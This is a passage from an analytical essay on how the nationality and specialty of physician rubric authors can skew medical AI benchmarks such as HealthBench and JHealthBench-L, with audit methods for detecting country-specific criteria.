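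The doctors could ask for more information, including a test for C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises in the blood with infection and inflammation. Norwegian guidelines recommend the test in several situations. In the UK, NICE suggests considering it for lower respiratory infections when the clinical assessment is inconclusive. Among the doctors who answered the question, 90% of those in Norway and 5% of those in the UK used the test routinely.

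Norwegian doctors asked for the CRP result in 77% of cases and British doctors in 28%. Both groups could get the result with one click, so a lack of equipment can't explain the difference. British doctors followed the habits of their own clinics even though the usual constraints didn't apply, and a physician who writes a rubric at home is in a similar position.

The two groups differed much less in prescribing than in testing, so looking only at the tests would greatly overestimate how differently they treat patients. British doctors prescribed antibiotics in 42% of cases and Norwegian doctors in 39%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.96 to 1.94, so a moderate difference remains possible. British doctors also initially rated the need for antibiotics higher, at 3.38 against 2.82 on a scale from 0 to 6.

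### Specialty as a rival explanation

Physicians' specialties also affect panel ratings. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure consistently rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors. Panels from a single discipline also rate more indications as appropriate than mixed panels do. A panel with many surgeons could therefore look American because it favours surgery, even if its members live elsewhere.

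Specialty is hard to separate from nationality because countries divide medical work differently. An American panel on coronary procedures had three heart surgeons, three invasive cardiologists, one non-invasive cardiologist and two internists. A Spanish panel had four heart surgeons, four invasive cardiologists and four non-invasive cardiologists, but no internists, because internists in Spain don't take part in these decisions. A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates had only urologists for a similar reason. If researchers copy each country's usual division of work, specialty varies along with nationality. They could instead use the same mix of specialties on both panels, but then one panel would no longer represent the people who make the decision in its country.

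Differences in specialty could explain part of the gap between Brook and colleagues' panels. They could also affect the filmed-patient experiment, which included internists in the US and Germany but only general practitioners in the UK. They can't explain the CRP result, because Nurek and colleagues recruited general practitioners in both countries. Counting physicians' home countries is therefore not enough to identify national skew in a rubric project. If the Americans in a pool are mostly specialists and the British are mostly general practitioners, an apparent national skew in the criteria may be due to specialty instead.

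### From panels to rubrics

Brook and colleagues' study is probably the closest match to rubric writing in one respect, because its panellists judged what care *should* be, with cost set aside, and rubric authors do roughly the same. The filmed-patient and CRP experiments recorded what doctors would do, including habits they might not defend if asked.

The filmed-patient experiment also resembles rubric writing in that its open questions required doctors to come up with each item themselves. Only 9% of the German doctors brought up smoking, compared with 55% of the British. I doubt that many German doctors would reject the line "advises the patient to stop smoking" if they saw it in a draft rubric. National differences may therefore be larger in what physicians write than in what they reject, and foreign physicians who review only the lines already in a rubric could miss those differences.

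Other features of the RAND/UCLA method apply less well to rubrics. Its panellists share a literature review and a set of definitions, and they meet to discuss disagreements. A physician who writes criteria alone has none of this, so practice in their home country can influence the criteria more. The method also automatically classes a polarised panel's verdict as "uncertain", and a rubric line has no equivalent category. However, rubric authors may know that the answers will go to people all over the world and adjust for it, whereas the older panels rated care for an average hospital that they probably pictured in their own country.

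The old percentages shouldn't be used to predict the skew in a modern rubric. They do show that the assumption behind the earlier calculations, that every physician follows home practice, is too strong. The CRP figures allow a rough correction. Suppose that a share p of rubric authors are Norwegian, the rest are British, and each author rewards the test as often as doctors from that country asked for it. The share of rubrics that reward it is then:

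**0.77p + 0.28(1−p)**

At p = 0.7 this gives 62%, compared with 70% if all Norwegians and no British authors rewarded the test. Replacing an entirely British pool with an entirely Norwegian one would raise the share from 28% to 77%, about half the full swing from 0 to 100%. That would still change the default, because most rubrics would reward the test once Norwegians made up about 45% of the pool. For prescribing antibiotics, the same replacement would lower the share from 42% to 39%.

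## Finding out who wrote and graded the rubrics

In the Norwegian and British example, the default changed once Norwegians made up about 45% of the authors. To make that calculation for a real project, an auditor has to learn who the physicians are, what each did, and where they practise. Published accounts rarely give all of this.

### What each project discloses

Earlier sections discussed HealthBench, ClinConsensus and JHealthBench-L, but other projects use clinicians in quite different ways. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) collected expert reference answers to 47 questions on women's health. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), physicians graded short answers to exam-style questions. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi,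 Rajput and colleagues at Google, 2026) used a language model to turn BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, into test cases. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks in electronic health records. *HealthBench Professional* (2026), OpenMFM's review for clinicians of OpenAI's newer benchmark, describes how physicians checked the benchmark's examples.

The table's last row groups five more projects. Med-PaLM, which answers medical questions, and AMIE, which holds diagnostic conversations, are earlier Google systems. MedHELM is a large suite of medical tests, NOHARM is a safety test based on electronic consultations, and AfriMed-QA is a set of medical questions from Africa.

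| Project | Number of physicians | What they did | Countries and shares | What "country" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 | Wrote rubrics; 186 also graded answers | 60 countries; shares not found | Anywhere a physician has practised |
| HealthBench Professional | Total not found; at least 3 per example | Checked examples in three phases | Not found | Not found |
| *ClinConsensus* | 141, plus 135 others | The 141 wrote and reviewed cases; the 135 helped set the pass mark | China only | Place of work and licence |
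| JHealthBench-L, by Hisada and colleagues | 8 | 5 adapted rubrics; all 8 reviewed and graded | Japan only | Licence |
| BMJ Best Practice cases, by Bergamaschi and colleagues | 9 in the main physician study | Took the test | Not found | Not found |
| German questions, by Philipp and colleagues | 10 | Graded answers | Not found | Not found |
| WHBench, by Maurya and colleagues | Total not found; 4–6 experts per question | Wrote reference answers | Not found | Degrees only, which show training |
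| *PhysicianBench* | 11 | Checked tasks | Not found | Not found |
| Med-PaLM, AMIE, MedHELM, NOHARM, AfriMed-QA | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

A figure marked "Not found" may still be in an appendix or a data file, so the label doesn't mean that the developer kept it secret. But a row without shares can't support the claim that a pool is mostly American or British. PhysicianBench recruited its 11 clinicians through institutional networks at Stanford University in California, but its table of annotators gives only each person's department and years of experience, so the country column has to stay empty.

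A headcount can also cover physicians who neither wrote criteria nor graded answers. The nine primary care physicians in Google's study, for example, wrote management plans for 200 cases, before and after seeing advice from an AI system, and an LLM grader scored the plans. An auditor would want to know about the physicians who rated AI-written plans to calibrate that grader, but their number and countries were not found.

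The 11 clinicians listed as annotators in PhysicianBench checked that each test task matched the answer a board-certified subspecialist had already given in an electronic consultation. They also checked that the task made clinical sense and didn't endanger the patient. The subspecialists therefore set the clinical standard, but they don't appear in the table of annotators.

When a project mentions physicians' countries, these may be where the physicians trained, hold a licence, work now or once worked. Only the country where a physician works now determines the home guideline.

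WHBench lists the credentials of its obstetrics and gynaecology experts as MBBS, DNB, MS, MD(US) and MRCOG(UK), but this doesn't show where they practise. The MBBS is the basic medical degree in Britain, India and many other countries. The DNB is an Indian specialist qualification, and doctors from all over the world sit the British MRCOG examination. The list also combines several people's credentials, so readers can't tell who holds which. The project's partner company has fertility nurses in all 50 US states, but that describes the company's network rather than the panel. Some panel members were nurses, so "physician-written" would be slightly inaccurate here.

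### The "60 countries" claim

The best-known description of a rater pool is HealthBench's, but its wording has changed as news outlets have repeated it. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* cites OpenAI as saying that its 262 physicians "have practiced in 60 countries". HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes them as "practicing across 60 countries", which refers to where they work now. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes 262 doctors "from" 60 countries, which most readers would take to mean their countries of origin.

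OpenAI's version is the weakest of the three claims. It counts every country where any of the physicians has ever worked, so one doctor can add five countries to the total. The published wording is consistent with all 262 working in the same country today, provided that 59 of them had each once worked in a different foreign country, though nothing suggests that this is the real pool.

Suppose instead that every physician has exactly one home country. The count still says very little, because a country with one physician adds as much to it as a country with 200. A better measure is the effective number of countries:

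**effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares of all countries)**

If a pool is evenly divided among 10 countries, each share is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and the effective number is 10. The more the pool is concentrated in a few countries, the further the effective number falls below the actual number of countries. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration.

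A hypothetical pool could match HealthBench's 262 physicians and 60 countries with 203 physicians in one country and one in each of the other 59. The country with 203 physicians has a share of 203/262, or 77%, and the square of that share is 0.600. The squares of the other 59 shares add up to less than 0.001. The effective number of countries is 1 ÷ 0.601, or 1.7.

| Hypothetical pool of 262 physicians in 60 countries | Largest country's share | Effective number of countries |
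|---|---|---|
| 203 in one country, 1 in each of the other 59 | 77% | 1.7 |
| 102 in each of two countries, 1 in each of the other 58 | 39% | 3.3 |
| 5 in each of 22 countries, 4 in each of the other 38 | 2% | 59.3 |

A press release could describe all three pools in the same words. The sum of squares also matters for voting, because it is the chance that two physicians drawn at random share a home country (if the same person can be drawn twice). That chance is 60% in the first pool and under 2% in the third, so a second reviewer from the first pool will often come from the same country as the author.

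The effective number of countries can also mislead, because it treats every country as different even when several follow the same rule. If 40% of a pool practise in the United States and the other 60% are spread evenly over 12 countries that all diagnose hypertension from 140/90, the effective number is 5.3. The Americans are by far the largest national group, yet 60% of the pool would say that the patient with the reading of 134/84 doesn't have hypertension, so the largest country doesn't set the default here.

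For each topic on which guidelines diverge, an auditor should therefore group the countries by the guideline they follow and calculate each group's share. In this example, the two groups have shares of 0.4 and 0.6, so p for the American threshold is 0.4. The grouping will differ by topic, because two countries with the same blood pressure threshold may still have different guidelines on when to order a CRP test.

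### Headcount against share of criteria

A physician who writes no criteria has no direct influence on what a rubric rewards. In the earlier calculation with one author per rubric, p was the share of rubrics written by physicians who follow guideline A. That equals their share of the physicians only if everyone writes the same number of rubrics.

Three separate groups wrote the ClinConsensus cases, and other physicians handled quality control for two of those groups.

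| Group | Authors | Cases | Cases per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | about 1,800 | 18 |
| B | 12 | 200 | 17 |
| C | 7 | about 500 | 71 |

Seven of the 119 authors, or 6%, wrote about 20% of the cases. Every case has 30 criteria, so they also wrote about 20% of the benchmark's 75,000 criteria. This doesn't change the national mix, because all the authors worked in China. But the authors in group C wrote about four times as many cases each as those in group A. If one country's physicians in a mixed pool each wrote four times as many cases as everyone else, they would write half the rubrics with 20% of the headcount and 63% with 30%.

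Such differences are to be expected because rubrics take a long time to write. ClinConsensus estimates roughly 8 to 16 physician-hours per case, so 71 cases would take one person about 570 to 1,140 hours. Few practising physicians have that much time, and those who do can end up writing a large share of the criteria.

The points on each criterion matter as well as the number of criteria. An auditor can add up the points on the criteria that each country's physicians wrote, counting penalties as positive numbers so they don't cancel the rewards, and divide by the total for all countries. If British physicians wrote many 1-point criteria and American physicians wrote fewer 9-point criteria, each country's share of the points would be quite different from its share of the criteria.

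The share should also be calculated only from cases on which guidelines disagree. A physician who wrote 500 criteria about wound care has no effect on the default for blood pressure. In small projects, there can be just one relevant author. Five specialists adapted the JHealthBench-L rubrics, and Hisada and colleagues report that three took 20 cases each and the cardiologist and the neurologist took 10 each. If a similar international project gave its only blood pressure case to one author, p for that topic would be 0 or 1, regardless of who else was in the pool.

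Some of a rubric's authors may be outside the project that published it. JHealthBench-L's eight physicians are all Japanese, but its rubrics began as HealthBench rubrics, which a language model translated and redrafted. The eight physicians checked every line and could change anything, but they wrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Of the 1,012 criteria that the Japanese version kept, only 14 received different points. Most decisions about what deserves credit, and how much, therefore started with HealthBench's 262 physicians, who wouldn't appear in a list of the Japanese team.

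A source text can also set the default, as the American guideline did for the Chinese lung-cancer criteria. Bergamaschi and colleagues drew on 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, of which 354 (81%) were American editions and 82 were international. All 3,200 cases in the main test came from the American editions, so its default is American even though BMJ is a British publisher. Another 630 cases, about recently changed advice, also came from the American editions. Only the remaining 731 cases, built to expose regional differences, have both an American and an international standard, so 84% of the 4,561 cases have only an American one. The international editions also draw partly on American guidelines.

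In the German study, the standard also came largely from the source material. Philipp and colleagues took their questions and reference answers from a flashcard collection that medical students and experts maintain for the German state medical examination. The graders saw the reference answer next to each answer they judged. A physician from another country might have marked some answers differently without it, but seeing it would have brought their verdicts closer to what German students learn.

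That study gives more detail about who graded what. Nine of the ten physicians each received 1,000 sets of answers, including 200 that all ten rated. Two physicians rated each of the remaining sets, and the tenth voted only when those two left an answer without a majority. This gave the tenth physician the deciding vote on disputed answers, where a difference in national practice is most likely to show up. An auditor should ask who breaks ties and how often, because that person can have far more than an equal share of the influence.

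### Recruitment terms

The mix of countries the physicians come from depends on how a project recruits them. PhysicianBench used a university's contacts, and WHBench relied on volunteers. Seven of the eight physicians who worked on JHealthBench-L were paid outside contractors. Developers can also hire data vendors, companies that recruit experts and pay them to produce training and test data.

Some vendors may accept only physicians with an American or British licence, but a search found no vendor page stating that requirement. An auditor should therefore ask about it for each project, though the answer may be hard to get. *ClinConsensus*, for example, gives only rough construction costs because the exact terms of its vendor contracts are commercially confidential.

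A licence requirement would matter a great deal, and a diverse pool wouldn't rule one out. A vendor that required an American licence and current practice in the United States could still recruit 262 physicians who were born, trained or formerly employed in 60 countries, and all of them would now treat patients under American guidelines. If the vendor required only the licence, it could admit someone who has kept the licence but moved to another country.

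Screening tests and training can have a similar effect. If applicants have to grade a sample case and the answer key uses a threshold of 130/80, a British physician who applies the NICE threshold could fail. The largest group of ClinConsensus authors went through "guideline training" and a pilot round before starting. It isn't clear whether the guidelines were clinical ones or just instructions for writing cases. An auditor should ask for the materials, since training in one country's clinical guideline could make authors follow it wherever they practise.

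### What to request from the developer

Most of the fields below belong in two linked files, one with a row per physician and one with a row per criterion.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A code for each physician, used in every file | Linking people to their work without naming them |
| Country of current practice when the work was done | Identifying the home guideline |
| Countries of training and licence, in separate columns | Checking what a published count of countries means |
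| Specialty and place of work, such as a hospital or general practice | Separating national differences from differences between specialties |
| Each role held: writing, voting, grading, breaking ties | Calculating separate shares for each step |
| Author, topic and points of every criterion | Calculating the share of criteria on divergent cases |
| Origin of the text: a physician, a language model, an older rubric or a named guideline | Finding authorship outside the pool |
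| Rejected and edited criteria, with each reviewer's vote | Seeing whether voting removed one country's advice |
| Each grader's verdict on each answer | Comparing graders from different countries |
| Job advertisements, eligibility rules, screening tests and training materials, including those of vendors | Finding out how recruitment shaped the pool |

Developers may reasonably object that this would expose the physicians. *ClinConsensus* withholds physician identifiers partly to protect the annotators' privacy. In the hypothetical pool where 59 countries have one physician each, a colleague could recognise someone from the country name alone. But developers can publish detailed records without names, as JHealthBench-L has done with its anonymised revision logs.

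A developer could also replace each physician's country with the guideline the physician follows on a given topic, such as "130/80" or "140/90" for hypertension. This puts physicians from small countries into larger groups and provides the information needed to calculate p. If the developer will release only one set of figures, the auditor should ask for the share of points on divergent cases that came from each guideline group.

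## Checking the rubric text for one country's practice

An auditor can examine the rubric criteria even if the developer won't release anything about the physicians who wrote them. The text can show which criteria are right in one country and wrong in another, though not where the physicians practise. The audit starts with a keyword search. Clinicians then classify the criteria, and the auditor compares the clinical ones with more than one country's guidelines.

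### Searching for national terms

Hisada and colleagues had a language model tag each JHealthBench-L case with the kinds of local detail it contained. Their tags make a good checklist for searching rubric text. They include drugs and devices, guidelines, referral routes, emergency and advice lines, insurance, law, document formats, screening and vaccination, disease frequency, and diet. The table gives examples for an audit that compares American and British practice.

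| What to search for | Suggests the United States | Suggests the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline bodies | AHA, ACC, US Preventive Services Task Force | NICE, Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network |
| Drug names | acetaminophen, albuterol, epinephrine | paracetamol, salbutamol, adrenaline |
| Units for blood glucose | mg/dL | mmol/L |
| Emergency and advice lines | 911, the 988 crisis line | 999, NHS 111 |
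| Insurance and services | Medicaid, in-network provider | NHS, GP referral |

The auditor has to read every hit, because a national term isn't always a sign of skew. Laboratories in Japan also report glucose in mg/dL, and most of the world says paracetamol. The auditor should search the conversations as well as the rubrics, since a criterion that requires the emergency number 999 is correct if the conversation shows that the user lives in Leeds.

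HealthBench contains such terms. The Japanese team had to replace American helplines and an insurer's list of in-network providers, and to swap the AHA's blood pressure stages for those of the Japanese Society of Hypertension. Searching for phone numbers alone would miss most of this. The specialists marked at least one kind of localisation in 54 of the 79 cases. Guidelines came up in 19 cases, drugs or devices in 15, care pathways in 14 and emergency contacts in only 10.

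Even a thorough search will miss criteria that apply a national standard without naming it. "Identifies stage 1 hypertension", the 7-point criterion for the adult with a reading of 134/84, contains no organisation, drug, unit or phone number. Searching for the phrase doesn't help, because NICE also uses "stage 1 hypertension", but for clinic readings from 140/90 upwards. Finding the problem requires comparing the reading in the conversation with a threshold that the criterion doesn't mention. Drug names can be just as uninformative, as in the enoxaparin criterion, because enoxaparin has the same name in most countries.

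A local term can also hide a foreign assumption. After the specialists had revised the Japanese rubrics, reviewers found five criteria that still didn't fit Japan, and all five contained a newly added Japanese term. One type of error was naming a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

### Sorting criteria into four classes

Clinicians therefore have to read the criteria and sort them into four types. A neutral criterion is correct in every country in the audit. A conditional criterion states the country or health system for which it holds. An openly national criterion cites one country's guideline, service or drug name and applies it to everyone. A silently national criterion also applies one country's practice to everyone but doesn't name the source, for example when it uses that country's threshold or first-choice drug.

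Here is how an auditor comparing American and British practice might code some possible criteria for the 134/84 case, in which the user names no country.

| Criterion | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a healthy diet and regular exercise | Neutral | Both guidelines support this |
| If the user is in the United States, identifies stage 1 hypertension | Conditional | It states where the diagnosis holds |
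| Classifies the reading by the AHA/ACC stages | Openly national, American | It names an American source but applies to everyone |
| Identifies stage 1 hypertension | Silently national, American | The reading is above 130/80 but below 140/90 |
| Explains that the reading is below the threshold for hypertension | Silently national, British | The American threshold is lower |
| Recommends tablets if the average is still 130/80 or higher after six months of lifestyle changes | Silently national, American | NICE recommends only healthy living and another measurement |
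| Penalty: tells the user that the next measurement can wait two years | Silently national, American | NICE allows up to five years |
| Gives appropriate advice about the reading | Neutral wording | The grader has to choose the standard |

The penalty is easy to overlook because it mentions neither a diagnosis nor a threshold. It would still cost a British answer points.

The last criterion needs a separate flag, as do two general criteria in the list by Yang and colleagues. One requires a diagnosis based on the "latest clinical guidelines and evidence", and the other requires a response that follows the latest guidelines for the condition. Neither specifies a country. A text audit can only list such criteria, and finding out which guideline the grader uses requires testing the grader.

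The choice of clinicians matters as much as the definitions. An American physician may well code "identifies stage 1 hypertension" as neutral because it is correct in American practice. At least one clinician from each country being compared should therefore code every criterion independently and cite a guideline passage for each decision. When clinicians disagree about whether a criterion is neutral or national, their citations will usually show whether the guidelines differ.

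Even clinicians from one country are likely to disagree about some rubrics. In the JHealthBench-L project, two Japanese physicians judged whether each rubric needed no changes, minor edits or major edits for use in Japan. They gave the same answer for 43 of 80 rubrics. A language model agreed with the first physician on 33 of 79. The team concluded that these ratings couldn't predict which cases needed work, so the specialists reviewed every case in full.

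A language model can still review far more text than clinicians can. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (2025), Hisada, Endo and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each of the 5,000 HealthBench cases suited Japan. It rated 4,106 of the conversations as directly usable, but only 1,956 of the rubrics. It judged that another 2,855 rubrics needed adjustment and that 189 didn't apply to Japan at all.

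The model gave one label to each case's whole rubric, and a single local detail could be enough for "needs adjustment". The study presents this as a finding that over 60% of the *criteria* need localisation, but the share of criteria that do could be much smaller. If each criterion independently had an 8% chance of needing a change, about 60% of rubrics with 11 criteria would contain at least one that did.

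No Japanese clinician checked these labels, and a published example shows why that matters. The model rejected a psoriasis rubric because one criterion accepts short-term use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, without a doctor's supervision, and clobetasol is a prescription drug in Japan. The criterion may be unwise, but clobetasol also requires a prescription in the United States and Britain, so the model's reason doesn't link the criterion to a particular country.

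The other example concerns diet after a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The criterion lists foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. An answer in Japanese that recommended tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) didn't earn the points. The list is silently national, since it assumes a Western diet without saying so. However, the grader also objected that the answer didn't recommend eating more protein to feel full, so a Japanese list of foods might not have changed the verdict.

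For a large benchmark, a sensible compromise is to read all the search hits and a random sample of the remaining criteria. Suppose that a search of HealthBench leaves 40,000 criteria without a hit, and clinicians find that 20 of a random 400 assume one country's practice without saying so. That is 5%, which suggests that the search missed about 2,000 such criteria in total, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,300 to 3,000. The sample identifies only 20 of them.

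### Tracing criteria to guidelines

A clinician's classification is more convincing when it rests on a guideline passage, but rubrics seldom cite one. Chen and colleagues point out that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence, and gives no reason for prioritizing one point over another. An auditor therefore has to work out the source of each criterion.

*Position* shows how to check a whole benchmark, using all 1,135 criteria from 525 example conversations in HealthBench Professional. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first removed 150 criteria with no medical content, and the researchers checked all of these by hand. The model then searched in several steps for a passage in a guideline or similar authoritative document that supported each remaining criterion. After manual checks, the researchers assumed an error rate of at most 3%.

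| Result | Criteria | What it could mean for national skew |
|---|---|---|
| A verbatim passage supports the criterion | 881 | Another country's guideline may contradict it |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | The author may have made a mistake or followed another country's guideline |
| The guideline doesn't cover the point | 67 | Another country's guideline may cover it |
| The guideline reports a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | Practice may differ between countries |
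| Not clinical | 150 | Some may reward asking where the user lives |

*Position* doesn't say which countries' guidelines the model used, and it gives the results for individual criteria only in an accompanying repository. Without that information, the 881 supported criteria are no evidence for or against national skew. If physicians from one country wrote all the criteria and the model checked them against that country's guidelines, it would find support for nearly all of them. The 28 contradictions are just as hard to interpret, since a correct British criterion would count as a contradiction if the model compared it with an American guideline.

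The researchers excluded the criteria about seeking context, in the last row of the table, because they were interested in medical facts, but an auditor checking for national skew should keep any that reward asking for the user's country.

The study suggests that the choice of guideline strongly influences rubrics. The researchers cautiously estimate that 86% of the clinical criteria follow an authoritative text, while they cite large studies in which only about 55% to 60% of actual care followed guidelines. They suspect that physicians may defer to official documents when given an abstract grading task. If so, national guidelines could shape a rubric more strongly than they shape the same physicians' daily work.

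To detect skew, an auditor has to compare each clinical criterion with at least two countries' guidelines and record whether each guideline supports it, contradicts it or doesn't cover the point. For a reading of 134/84, the AHA/ACC guideline would support the criterion "Identifies stage 1 hypertension", while the NICE guideline would contradict it. Both would support "Recommends regular exercise". Only criteria that one guideline supports and the other contradicts show which country the rubric favours.

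Suppose an audit finds 40 such criteria, of which 30 follow the American guideline and 10 follow the British one. The American share is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. The real uncertainty is greater if several criteria come from one case, because one author's choice may explain them all. The auditor should compare the points as well as the counts.

This comparison can't find advice that the physicians left out of the rubrics. To find it, the auditor has to list each guideline's recommendations and check whether any criterion rewards them. The British list, for example, would include NICE's recommendation to confirm a high blood pressure reading outside the clinic. If the rubrics for relevant cases reward most of the American recommendations but few of the British ones, the omissions are evidence of skew even though no individual criterion is wrong.

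### The same answers under two rubrics

Reading the criteria shows which ones reflect national practice, but not how often that practice changes a score. JHealthBench-L measured this by grading the same answers with both a translated rubric and a localised one.

Hisada and colleagues first had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translate HealthBench cases into Japanese. They selected 300 candidates from the conversations with patients and other lay users. The model rated 30 of these as usable as translated, 150 as needing minor edits and 120 as needing major ones. GPT-5.5 then searched the web and drafted a Japanese version of each case and rubric, citing its sources and leaving the points unchanged.

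The specialists revised 80 of the cases. Two other physicians reviewed them, and then some of the paper's authors, including physicians, settled the remaining questions. They dropped one case, a request to translate English into French, because it couldn't be localised. This left 79 cases with 1,022 criteria, compared with 1,030 in the plain translation of the same cases.

To find out why the criteria had changed, the team had two language models each compare the versions twice. A criterion got a definite label only if all four results agreed.

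| Reason for the difference | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Adaptation to Japanese healthcare | 335 |
| Wording only | 231 |
| General improvement, including corrected errors | 58 |
| No unanimous label | 148 |
| No change | 240 |
| New criterion | 10 |

The 335 Japan-specific criteria make up a third of the total. That share isn't an estimate for HealthBench as a whole, because the team deliberately chose mostly cases that seemed to need localisation.

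Eighteen models, chosen partly to compare training methods, then answered each conversation three times. In 44 cases the Japanese conversation was the same in both versions, so the team could grade each answer twice, once with the translated rubric and once with the localised one. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, graded the answers.

Language models don't always give the same verdict twice, so the team also had the model regrade unchanged criteria to measure this noise. Its verdicts on them flipped between met and not met 7.3% of the time.

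| Criteria | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Identical text and points | 7.3% |
| New translation with no substantive change | 10.7% |
| All criteria with modified text | 17.7% |
| Drafts that GPT-5.5 had restructured for Japan | 25.5% |
| Criteria that physicians or authors changed in the later review | 28.3% |

The 25.5% group, which the paper describes as Japan-specific adaptations, consists of criteria that GPT-5.5 labelled as needing new content or logic when it wrote the draft. The final benchmark contains 141 of them, and they aren't the same set as the 335 criteria in the previous table.

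The modified criteria flipped at a rate about 10 percentage points above the noise rate. Some of that comes from rephrasing, since even a retranslation with the same meaning raised the rate to 10.7%. The restructured drafts flipped about 15 points more often than the retranslated lines, and that gap probably better indicates how much the change in content mattered.

Among the 335 Japan-specific criteria, answers triggered the negative ones 7.1 percentage points less often after localisation (95% interval 0.6 to 11.7). Some answers had therefore lost points under the translated rubrics for advice that was acceptable in Japan.

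### The chest-pain case and the stable ranking

None of this would be obvious from the overall results. The average score rose by only 0.027 with the localised benchmark, and the models stayed in much the same order. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.817. This means that about 14 of the 153 possible pairs among the eighteen models changed places.

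The chest-pain case from Brazil shows that many verdicts can change with little effect on the ranking. One of its 25 criteria gives 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance. The translated rubric required a Brazilian emergency number, so none of the 54 answers (three from each of the 18 models) earned those points.

The localised rubric required 119 instead, and 48 of the same 54 answers earned the points. The other six also told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department, but didn't give the number. The translated rubric had therefore withheld 9 points from every model for giving suitable advice, an error that could lower every score without changing which model came first.

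Only 4 of the 25 verdicts changed for the answer whose score rose from 0.51 to 0.84. The answer told the user not to drive, to call 119, and to use #7119, a Japanese advice line for people unsure whether they need an ambulance. A keyword search would have found the Brazilian phone numbers in the translated rubric, but not the penalty for failing to recommend aspirin, because that line doesn't mention a country.

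A stable ranking would also be of little help to a developer who used the translated rubric for training, because training compares answers from a single model. If one answer in a group gave a Japanese user the Brazilian number, it would score 9 points more on that line than the others, and training would make the mistake more likely.

### Country dependence and the authors' nationality

These results show that many criteria depend on the country, but they don't show where the physicians who wrote them came from. The Brazilian numbers were correct for the original user, and a physician from any country could have looked them up. The team briefed its physicians with an Italian case about cough syrup, which isn't among the 79. If the team had replaced the Italian product with a Japanese one and left the rubric unchanged, the rubric would have penalised an accurate statement about the new product's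 ingredients. Hisada and colleagues also mention criteria in the original benchmark that require American or Russian crisis lines. At least some of HealthBench's local details therefore reflect the supposed user's country rather than one dominant group of rubric writers.

Errors in the original rubrics also complicate the comparison. Hisada and colleagues report that over a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from HealthBench itself and had nothing to do with Japan. In one emergency case, an answer lost 8 points for telling the user to follow the dispatcher's instructions, which is good advice, so the team changed the penalty to a reward. The translated version kept all such errors, so part of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from these repairs. The separate label for general improvements helps isolate them, but language models assigned the labels.

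One of these errors could easily mislead an auditor looking for national differences. A breastfeeding woman with postnatal depression asks when to take her sertraline, an antidepressant, so that she feels less groggy. One criterion deducts 10 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses without first consulting her psychiatrist, while another awards 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip doses. The team attributes such contradictions to merging several physicians' rubrics. The physicians might have been from countries with different practices or might have been colleagues who disagreed, and an auditor can't tell which from the text alone.

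The Japanese comparison also differs from the 134/84 case because the language of the conversation suggested where the user lived. The models had good reason to give a Japanese phone number, but the translated rubrics gave no credit for it. The comparison can't show whether the rubric would favour an American, British or other answer to an English-language question with no clue about the country.

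## Scoring answers to cases on which national guidelines disagree

An auditor can also directly measure which country's guideline a rubric favours when the user's country is unknown. The auditor finds cases on which two national guidelines disagree, writes two answers to each case, one following each guideline, and sees which scores higher. Much of the work is finding enough cases where the guidelines really differ.

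### Building divergent cases from paired guidelines

Bergamaschi and colleagues at Google published a method for doing this on a large scale. They took the 82 topics for which they had both a US and an International edition of BMJ Best Practice, and had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, work through each pair in three steps.

The model first listed possible differences, such as a different first-line drug, diagnostic threshold, maximum dose or reason to operate. It was instructed to ignore differences that wouldn't change what a clinician does, such as the names acetaminophen and paracetamol, the spellings "appendectomy" and "appendicectomy", or the same threshold in mg/dL and mmol/L. For each remaining difference, the model recorded both recommendations and copied a passage from each edition as proof. The method can therefore find differences that a keyword search misses.

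In the second step, the model checked each difference against the full text of both editions. It rejected a difference if another section of the text gave the same recommendation, if both editions offered both options equally, or if clinicians following the two editions would reach the same concrete decision. The model rated its confidence in each difference from 1 to 5, and the pipeline kept only those rated 4 or 5.

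The last step was to write a patient whose care depends on the difference. For example, a laboratory result can fall between the two editions' thresholds, or the patient can have the one drug intolerance that leads the editions to different treatments. The reading of 134/84 also works because it lies between the American and British thresholds, but 115/75 or 150/95 would not. Each patient had a US and an International version, set in similar clinics, and each version had its own reference answer. This answer covered the patient's care as a whole and stated both the recommendation to follow and the alternative to avoid.

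This produced 731 pairs, or about nine per topic. Gemini models did the extraction, checking and writing, and no specialist wrote or checked the pairs individually, so an error in one step could easily get past the next. The International edition draws on American, British, European and other sources, so it isn't any single country's guideline. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that both editions mainly reflect rich countries.

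An auditor comparing American and British practice would do better to run the same steps on the AHA/ACC and NICE texts and have a clinician from each country confirm every difference. BMJ's licence prevents Google from releasing the cases, but the paper includes condensed versions of the prompts.

To test a default, the auditor also has to remove every hint of the user's country. Google's pipeline removed the names of guideline bodies such as NICE from the patient descriptions, but it told the tested models the country in every regional run. An auditor would have to omit the country, along with country-specific spellings, drug names and phone numbers. Blood pressure units don't reveal whether the user is American or British, because clinics in both countries use millimetres of mercury. Glucose units do differ, so the safest solution is probably to give the result in both.

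### Two answers to the same case

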